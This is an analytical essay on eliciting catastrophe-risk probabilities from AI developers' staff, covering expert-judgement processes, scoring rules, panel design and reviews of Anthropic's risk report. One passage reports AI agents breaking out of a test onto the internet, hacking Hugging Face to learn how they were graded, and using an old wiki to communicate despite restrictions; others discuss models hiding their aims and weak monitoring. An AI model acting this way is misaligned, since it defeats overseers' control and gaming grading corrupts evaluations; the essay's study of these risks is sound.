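The nuclear industry has a method that separates people who argue for a view from people who judge it. In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake risk to nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States used expert judgement and reached significantly different results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts.

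NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes the current process, which gives people different roles:

- *Resource experts* present data and its limitations without recommending a conclusion.
- *Proponent experts* argue for a particular model and defend it against criticism, but have no say in how much weight it receives.
- *Evaluators* question everyone, then choose and weight the models that they find defensible. They have to be willing to criticise models they developed themselves.
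- *Peer reviewers* follow the study from the start. At the end, they write a letter stating whether it kept to the process and justified its conclusions.

The larger studies have at least three workshops. The first covers the data, the second is a debate between proponents, and in the third the evaluators hear criticism of their draft.

AI developers' staff would make good resource and proponent experts. In these roles, they would contribute what they know without setting the final figure. In the earlier example, two filters each miss one dangerous request in ten. Suppose an engineer argues that the filters fail independently and let 1% of dangerous requests through. A colleague who tests them argues for about 5.3%, because some failures have shared causes. Evaluators from outside the company hear both and give the engineer's view a weight of 30%. Their estimate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5.3% =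 4.0%.

The process also makes it harder for evaluators to aim for a convenient total. When a sponsor has already chosen a reactor design that can withstand a certain amount of shaking, the NRC advises against showing evaluators the numerical results midway through, because they would compare them with the design's limit. An AI company that has promised not to release a model above a certain level of risk creates the same temptation. The evaluators should settle their estimate for every step before anyone multiplies the estimates together.

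Evaluators can only weigh the arguments they hear, so if no employee dares to argue that the filters are poor, they may not consider that view. The SSHAC guidelines make the lead evaluator responsible for presenting the views of invited experts who can't attend, and an AI study could do the same for employees who want to contribute anonymously.

The process is also expensive, and the NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range of views. Canada, Japan, Spain and several other countries have used the process, which is evidence that people find it credible but not that its estimates are accurate.

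### Why a scoring rule can't reward honesty about extinction

A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to say what they believe, as long as they can collect the reward. Human extinction would prevent that. Suppose an employee believes the probability of extinction is 5%, and her penalty is the squared error of her stated probability, *r*. If extinction happens, nobody collects anything, so she only needs to consider the other 95%:

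Expected penalty = 0.95 × r²

This is smallest when *r* is zero. A rule that rewards honesty about the weather therefore rewards people for denying any chance of extinction.

The organisers could avoid this problem by paying in advance. They would give the employee $100 now, and the employee would repay it with a little extra in 2032 if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% should be willing to repay up to $105.26, compared with $101.01 at 1% and $100.10 at 0.1%. But ordinary interest over five years would far exceed the differences between these amounts.

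People could still collect a reward after a smaller catastrophe, such as an attack that killed a million people, but the incentive to report honestly would be weak. Suppose the organisers deduct $1,000 times the squared error from a bonus. An employee who believes the probability is 2% but reports 0.1% loses an average of 36 cents compared with reporting 2%. With the logarithmic score, at $1,000 per unit, she loses about $41. A few shares or the hope of a promotion could easily outweigh either amount.

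Researchers also have no way to check answers to some questions, such as those about the year 2100 or about how much an AI model contributed to an attack, so they have tried comparing people's answers with one another instead.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn more the better they predict other forecasters' answers. Suppose two panels estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and the organisers score each person in panel A by how close their estimate is to panel B's median. An employee in panel A who believes 5% should expect people in panel B to reach a similar figure if they are competent and trying to be right, so she writes about 5%. The organisers can pay her the next day. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post on forecasting, explains that the most accurate answer is the natural one for the panels to converge on if each expects the other to aim for accuracy.

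*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the method works for ordinary forecasting, but it may not work as well for people who share a stake.

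If both panels come from a company where everyone knows that the safe answer is 1%, the best prediction of the other panel's answer is 1%, whatever people privately believe. Using outsiders for panel B removes that problem but makes inside knowledge less useful. If an employee knows that the filters failed last month and that the outsiders have not heard about it, the employee will best predict the outsiders' answer by ignoring the failure.

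The organisers could let the outsiders hear the staff's evidence before the outsiders answer. Employees would then earn the most by predicting what well-informed outsiders will conclude. But an employee could still keep a failure secret and correctly predict that the outsiders' figure will be too low.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring for long-range questions that nobody can score in the usual way (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022). They accept that the gains might be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

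### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each person answers a question and estimates how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score is:

Score = ln(actual share who gave your answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

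Suppose the question is whether the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1%. Everyone at a company at first thinks it equally likely that 40% of the staff privately believe this or that only 10% do. An employee who believes it takes her own opinion as a sign that others share it. Her probability for the 40% case rises to 80%, and she expects 34% of the staff to agree with her. A colleague who doesn't believe it expects only 22% of the staff to believe it.

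The people who hold a view therefore expect it to be more common than their colleagues do. If everyone else answers honestly, the expected scores are:

| Employee's real belief | Answers "above 1%" | Answers "not above 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| Not above 1% | −0.33 | +0.02 |

Both employees do best by telling the truth, although nobody ever learns the real risk.

The method assumes that people start with the same beliefs about their colleagues, treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and expect others to be honest. It also needs a large group, since one person in a panel of six changes the share giving an answer by 17 percentage points. It would suit an anonymous survey of several hundred employees better than a SHELF session. Even there, it rewards people for reporting their beliefs, whether or not their stakes have biased those beliefs.

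### Payment on short-term indicators

Instead of waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, organisers can pay staff for accurate forecasts of things that will be known within a year or so, such as how many dangerous requests get past a filter. This gives employees a reason to be honest about those forecasts, but the payments don't reward honest estimates of how likely such outcomes are to lead to a catastrophe.

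Suppose an employee gives a 20% chance that an outside evaluator will find a model hiding its aims by the end of 2028. She puts the probability of a later catastrophe at 8% if that happens and 0.5% if it does not:

0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.0%

A payment can reward her for reporting the 20% honestly. If she wants a lower total, she can still change the 8% to 3%, which lowers the total to 1.0% without losing her any of the payment.

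The organisers can at least record her conditional probabilities and return to them later. If the evaluator does find such a model and she still says 1%, she has to explain why she no longer accepts the 8% she gave for that case. She may have a good reason, but the change will be visible.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive. Luck also has a large effect on a short forecasting record. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. This makes it hard for organisers to identify the best judges, but it matters less for encouraging honesty, because a proper scoring rule rewards honesty on every question.

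### Can a panel discount its own views?

SHELF asks the experts on a panel to judge what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing their views. An observer who knew that the experts owned shares in the company would discount what they said. When everyone on the panel has a stake, the experts therefore have to decide how much to discount their own views.

When RIO weighs an argument that anyone can check against the dossier, the argument is no weaker because a shareholder made it. Some inside knowledge can't be checked this way, such as an employee's impression that managers would really take a dangerous model offline. Listeners then have to decide whether to trust the employee, and the employee's shares are relevant to that decision.

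The facilitator might reduce the effect of stakes by asking whether someone who knew about the experts' shares in the developer would accept the group's figure. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan describes the facilitator as challenging the group "on behalf of RIO" (the rational impartial observer). The question may lead the group to reconsider, but a facilitator who proposed a better figure would be acting as an expert.

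The organisers could also tell the panel to assume that RIO knows about everyone's interests, so that the panel's figure allows for its members' bias. People tend to see bias more easily in others than in themselves, so the allowance would probably be too small. Readers might also correct for the same bias again. In the earlier calculation, a regulator who allowed for an unknown bias raised a panel's 2% to 3.5%. If the panel had already raised its own figure to 3.5%, a regulator who repeated the adjustment would get 5.9%.

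A clearer approach is to tell the panel to ignore its members' stakes and leave readers to make the entire adjustment for them. The report should then state that RIO assumed everyone on the panel was disinterested. The drawback is that the distribution no longer represents what an impartial observer would believe about the risk, which is what RIO was invented to capture.

Letting readers adjust for the staff's stakes themselves is probably good enough when a company estimates filter failures for internal use. If the company is publishing a probability of catastrophe, it would be better for real outsiders to hear the staff and make the final judgement, as in the SSHAC process. The outsiders could still use RIO to settle their differences, but they would not have to correct their own judgements for the effect of owning shares in the company.

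### A design for a staff elicitation

Suppose a government's AI safety institute wants a probability for the earlier question about a biological attack that kills more than one million people. It could organise the work like this:

1. *Panels.* The institute forms a panel of six at each of three developers, including one recent leaver. Nobody sits with their own manager. It also recruits six evaluators who own no shares in AI companies and who know about AI testing, biosecurity, public health, policing and statistics.
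2. *Facilitator.* The institute appoints one facilitator for all the sessions and pays in advance.
3. *Training.* Everyone declares their interests and practises with very small probabilities. In the valve project, the NRC used a chart of Americans' lifetime odds of dying from various causes, because most of the experts rarely worked with such numbers.
4. *Staff judgements.* Employees privately give medians and quartiles for filter failures, and the probability that a dangerous model will leak. They also give one probability for the whole question. They discuss their answers and revise them privately, without having to agree.
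5. *Debate.* Staff present their evidence and arguments to the evaluators, who have signed confidentiality agreements. Staff then predict the evaluators' median for the filters.
6. *Final judgement.* The evaluators use SHELF to judge each quantity and give a probability for each event. An analyst combines the steps only after they have settled all of them.
7. *Payment.* Staff receive small payments for predicting the evaluators' median and for accurate forecasts of short-term indicators. Nobody receives a payment based on the catastrophe question.

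The institute publishes the exact questions, the evaluators' names, and their judgements for each step and for the total. It gives the median and spread of all 18 staff estimates next to these, without naming companies. It also reports how many people declined to take part and lists the kinds of evidence it had to withhold. Developers may ask it to remove trade secrets from the dossier, but they can't change a figure or stop publication.

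A university archive holds the raw answers under code numbers, and a separate organisation holds the list that links codes to names. Neither gives the developers access. The second organisation destroys its list once the last indicator has been scored and the final payments made. A court could order the list's release before then, so the institute should tell employees this before they agree to take part.

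Bojke and colleagues found little empirical evidence behind almost any of the choices in existing elicitation guidelines, and this design is no exception:

| Part of the design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Private revision after discussion | Studies of IDEA found modest improvements |
| Payment for accurate short-term forecasts | Supported by a randomised experiment, but not with developers' staff |
| Predicting the evaluators' answer | Supported by the same experiment, with the same limitation |
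| Staff argue, outsiders decide | Long use in earthquake studies, but no test of accuracy |
| Practice with very small probabilities | Experts in NRC projects found it helpful |
| Declaring interests | Informs readers, but bias persists in people who know about their conflict |
| Random invitations, former staff, coded answers | Reasoning only |

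## Whether the resulting probabilities are good enough to act on

A probability is usable for a decision if its likely error would not change what the decision-maker does, so the same estimate can be good enough for one decision but not for another.

Suppose a panel of developers' staff puts the probability that a new model causes a catastrophe within five years at 1%, and the organisers think this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A single event has no true probability to compare this with, so "wrong" here means that careful people with the same evidence and no stake in the answer would give a different figure. Their figure would probably lie between 0.1% and 10%.

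If the law forbids the release of any model with a risk above 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), the error in the panel's estimate doesn't affect the decision. Even the low end of the range, 0.1%, is ten times the limit, so the regulator should stop the release. If the limit is 1%, the range extends to both sides of it, and the regulator can't tell from the estimate whether the risk is above the limit.

### Limits that stop a release

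If an estimate could be ten times too high or too low, it can settle a decision only when it is at least ten times above or below the limit. For a limit of 1%, the panel would have to estimate more than 10% or less than 0.1%. For a limit of 0.01%, it would have to estimate less than 1 in 100,000 to clear a model, and few people could defend such a figure. Under a very strict limit, a panel could therefore stop releases but hardly ever approve one.

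Aviation has a much stricter limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites the American rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers can work towards such a figure by testing an aircraft's parts and combining their failure rates, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that modern AI models are hard to divide into parts this way.

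A regulator who has to decide today must do so even if the range includes the limit. If the range from 0.1% to 10% covers 95% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean probability is about 2%, which is above a 1% limit. A regulator with more time should pay for evidence on whichever step in the estimate contributes most to the uncertainty. Legislators could also specify who gets the benefit of the doubt. If a developer had to show that the whole range was below 1%, and the range stayed this wide, the panel's central estimate would have to be 0.1% or less.

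### Ranking risks, tracking change and explaining disagreement

Ranking requires less accuracy, because an error that affects every estimate equally, such as halving every probability, leaves the order unchanged. But employees' errors may vary from one risk to another. Google's staff were too optimistic about finishing their own projects on time but not about outside news. An AI developer's staff might similarly rank an attack using a rival's model above one using their own, whatever the evidence. Estimates can also be too close to rank, as with the MIT Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

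A constant bias also cancels out when a company repeats the same question and compares the answers. Suppose staff always give a third of the figure they would give if they had no stake, and their estimate rises from 0.5% to 1%. Without the bias it would have risen from 1.5% to 3%, so staff are right that the risk doubled, even though both their estimates are too low. The comparison fails if their stake changes between the two rounds. A panel at Anthropic that met in October 2026 and again in December might have given different answers partly because the company's shares had started trading.

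The probabilities need the least accuracy when they are used to find out why insiders disagree. Suppose one employee gives a 5% chance that monitoring would catch a model copying itself to an outside computer, and another gives 60%. The company then has a good reason to test its monitoring, even if both figures are wrong. But the same disagreement makes their average less suitable for a release limit. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a critique of expert judgement in safety engineering, Rae and Alexander (2017) note that experts who disagree can't all be accurate.

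### The argument that no such number is fit for policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known case against using these probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts. They say that people who estimate the probability of human extinction from AI have none of these, so governments should not base policy on their figures. They accept that forecasts may help companies with private decisions, so their argument does not rule out a developer's internal use of a staff panel.

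There are no similar past cases from which to estimate the risk from AI. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and their answer might vary by 20% depending on which records they choose. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that this estimate would cover only today's technology.

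This premise is right about the catastrophe as a whole but weaker for the early steps towards one, which have begun to happen. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. Staff can now estimate how often such incidents will happen and compare their estimates with how often they do.

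The later steps remain a problem. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Nobody knows of a similar relationship that would let us use the frequency of hacked websites to estimate the risk of a million deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor think calculating the risk of an asteroid impact works only because it concerns a purely physical system. There is no similarly reliable theory of AI progress, and attempts to predict it have rested on much shakier assumptions, for example that a model as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain.

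Rae and Alexander reach the less sweeping conclusion that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight, but only for well-understood local mechanisms. That would include an engineer's estimate of how a filter they know well might fail, but not the same engineer's estimate of how a society would respond to an engineered pandemic. Experts might forecast better than other people because they have private information, understand the mechanism involved or are good at forecasting, but all three advantages are weakest when there are few past cases and nobody understands the mechanism well.

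They also doubt that private information helps much in estimating the risk of major accidents, because every such estimate has to go beyond the available data.

A forecaster who greatly exaggerates tiny risks could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who judge separate sets of events. One always gives the exact probability, and the other does the same except when the probability is below 1%, when it gives 1%. They calculate that each would need to make around a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

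The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters judge different events, and only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%. If both judged the same events, and all of them were that unlikely, fewer than 2,000 events would be enough with the logarithmic score. A company that asked staff 25 questions a month about unlikely mishaps could collect that many in under seven years. It could then identify people who exaggerate small risks, but it wouldn't know whether skill at judging mishaps carried over to catastrophes.

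A forecaster who is unsure expects the best logarithmic score from reporting the mean of their range. The mean can be well above the median, but it is also the probability that a decision-maker needs. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's further argument that the score pushes forecasters towards the high end of their range because the penalty for giving zero to something that then happens is infinite.

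Even if all three premises are right, they don't justify having no policy, because a government can't avoid acting as if it had a probability. Suppose that delaying a model for three months costs $1 billion, and that a million deaths would cost $10 trillion at $10 million each. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of those deaths by more than 1 in 10,000. A government that rejects the delay is acting as if the reduction were smaller, even if nobody has estimated it. The panel's 1% would be usable here despite its tenfold error, because even if the right figure were 0.1%, the delay would be worthwhile if it prevented more than a tenth of the risk.

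The same arithmetic also supports the sceptics' concern. With losses this large, someone could justify almost any restriction by putting the probability at 0.1% instead of 0.001%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a government has to be able to explain its reasons to those its policies restrict, such as companies that want to use openly released models. This is a serious objection to a staff panel, because much of the panel's reasoning would rest on confidential evidence. Outside evaluators could vouch for the conclusion, but the public would still have to trust those evaluators.

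### Words that hide numbers

Refusing to give numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. In its August risk report, Anthropic describes unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in most situations as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Two reasonable readers could interpret these words very differently:

| Claim | Reader A | Reader B |
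|---|---|---|
| The misalignment exists ("very unlikely") | 2% | 0.1% |
| Safeguards stop the harm ("somewhat likely") | 60% | 80% |
| The misalignment exists and safeguards would not stop the harm | 0.8% | 0.02% |

The readers differ by a factor of 40, and both could call their result "low".

Words also make it hard to check whether an argument is consistent. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, judging the misalignment "unlikely" based on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two. Suppose these mean 10% and 30%. If the four arguments are independent, someone who starts from even odds would end up at 0.2%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that the company would have noticed any earlier misbehaviour, the probability could stay close to 10%. If Anthropic had used numbers, readers could see which of these it had in mind.

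Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a forecast that AI will increase damage tenfold. If damage doesn't change, the forecast was wrong, whereas a forecast that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

For risks with little or no data, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest choosing a band that spans a factor of ten, such as 0.1% to 1%. This avoids false precision and is still more informative than "low". But a panel whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten might choose a neighbouring band by mistake, so bands do not solve the problem of a limit close to the estimate.

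### Decisions that need no probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that experts' subjective judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers can ask for things other than probabilities. Preparing for emergencies is a good example. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks judged likely to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

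Mengesha and colleagues suggest instead describing many different AI crises and asking what a government would need to be able to do in each. If a model copied itself to rented computers, the questions would include who would detect it and who would have the legal power to shut the computers down. In a small trial, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. They treat this result as an illustration, because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and did the rating themselves.

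A government could start such preparations while experts' estimates of the risk still differed a hundredfold. But deciding whether to release a particular model requires a probability, because almost any model could cause a crisis in some imaginable case.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

People who agree on a word can still miss things, as a review from October 2026 shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the company's claim that the risk from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

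Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable of causing a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

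The reasons matter because capability is the part most likely to change. Neither organisation published figures for the steps, so these are invented:

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe | 50% | 2% |
| If so, it is misaligned in a way that leads it to try | 1% | 20% |
| If so, safeguards fail | 20% | 25% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% |
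| The same, if the next model is 90% likely to be capable enough | 0.18% | 4.5% |

Both would call the current risk low, but their risk estimates for the next model would differ by a factor of 25. A structured elicitation, with a separate probability for each step, would have exposed this difference before the next model existed. It would also have shown which experiment might resolve it, in this case a better test for misalignment.

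An elicitation could also have put a figure on the reviewers' doubts about Anthropic's methods. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high. The reader thinks that a report like this one would conclude "low" nine times in ten if the risk were low, and six times in ten if it were high. After reading the report, the reader's probability that the risk is high should fall only to 6.9%:

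(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.87 = 0.069

But SHELF would not have produced better evidence. If the company's tests can't detect a model that hides its aims, six employees can't detect one by discussing those tests. An elicitation would have shown their ignorance as a wide range of probabilities, which is still more useful to a regulator than the word "low".

The November follow-up shows that more access does not remove the problem. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a great deal of other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it "plausible", which could mean 20% or 60%, that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

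### What rules and proposals ask of developers

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the code treats four kinds of risk as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign have to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The code also directs them to give staff who assess risks enough independence, and the right incentives, to do it without bias. Companies may express their estimates in words, scores or numbers, so either a SHELF panel's probabilities or a table that rates a risk "unlikely" would meet these requirements.

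*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use that limit to set thresholds for their models' capabilities. Companies would still base most release decisions on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. This is a sensible use of uncertain estimates. A panel could estimate how much a capability would raise the risk, and its figure would help set the threshold without deciding any single release.

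Developers' policies state their risk limits in words. Anthropic's current scaling policy describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". An earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic changed this because the total risk depends on several companies, but the new limit is harder to apply, since nobody can tell from one company's estimate whether the industry has kept to it.

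Three US proposals were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have required the government to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent before blocking a model, The Next Web reported in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds the draft tougher than the FRONTIER Act on some points and softer on others, and doubts that it would have been better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. A judge applying the draft's test would have to decide how probable a catastrophe must be to count as imminent, and company staff would be obvious witnesses.

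In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and evaluators inside the companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Evaluators need definite claims to check, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months. A published elicitation would help with the first problem by stating the exact question and the probability of each step, but it would do little to help anyone set a confident upper limit.

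### Honesty when an estimate can block a product

Employees have much more reason to adjust their answers if those answers can stop a release. Suppose the limit is 1%, and six employees privately believe the risk is 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 1.5%, 2% and 4%. Their median is 1.35%, so the company can't release the model. If the two in the middle both write 0.9% instead, the median falls to 0.9% and the release goes ahead. Neither has changed their answer by more than 0.6 percentage points, which is small enough that both could justify it to themselves as rounding.

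Using the mean instead of the median makes small adjustments less effective but lets anyone who exaggerates change the result more. The mean of the six honest answers is 1.7%. If the most worried employee writes 25% instead of 4%, the mean rises to 5.2%, while the median does not change. Someone who wants to stop the release therefore has a strong reason to exaggerate under the mean, and someone who wants it to go ahead has a reason to lower their answer slightly under the median.

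Keeping the limit secret would help, but a legal limit has to be public. Organisers can look for an unusual number of answers just below it, though six people are too few to show a clear pattern. They can also compare the answers with estimates the same employees gave before anyone proposed a release, and ask for an explanation if the estimates fell suddenly without new evidence.

The law could also make the consequences more gradual. Suppose each half a percentage point of estimated risk added a month of further testing before release. Lowering the median from 1.35% to 0.9% would then shorten testing by about 27 days, rather than determine whether the company could release the model. Employees would still have a reason to understate the risk, but a much weaker one. But the regulator would still have to refuse release above some level, and the stronger incentive would return near that level.

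A rule that penalises high estimates could also discourage developers from eliciting probabilities from their staff, because a developer that never asks has no awkward figure to hand to a regulator or a court. Requiring every developer to answer the same questions on the same dates would prevent this. It would be safer still to let staff estimates trigger only an outside review, and to apply the limit to the independent evaluators' figure.
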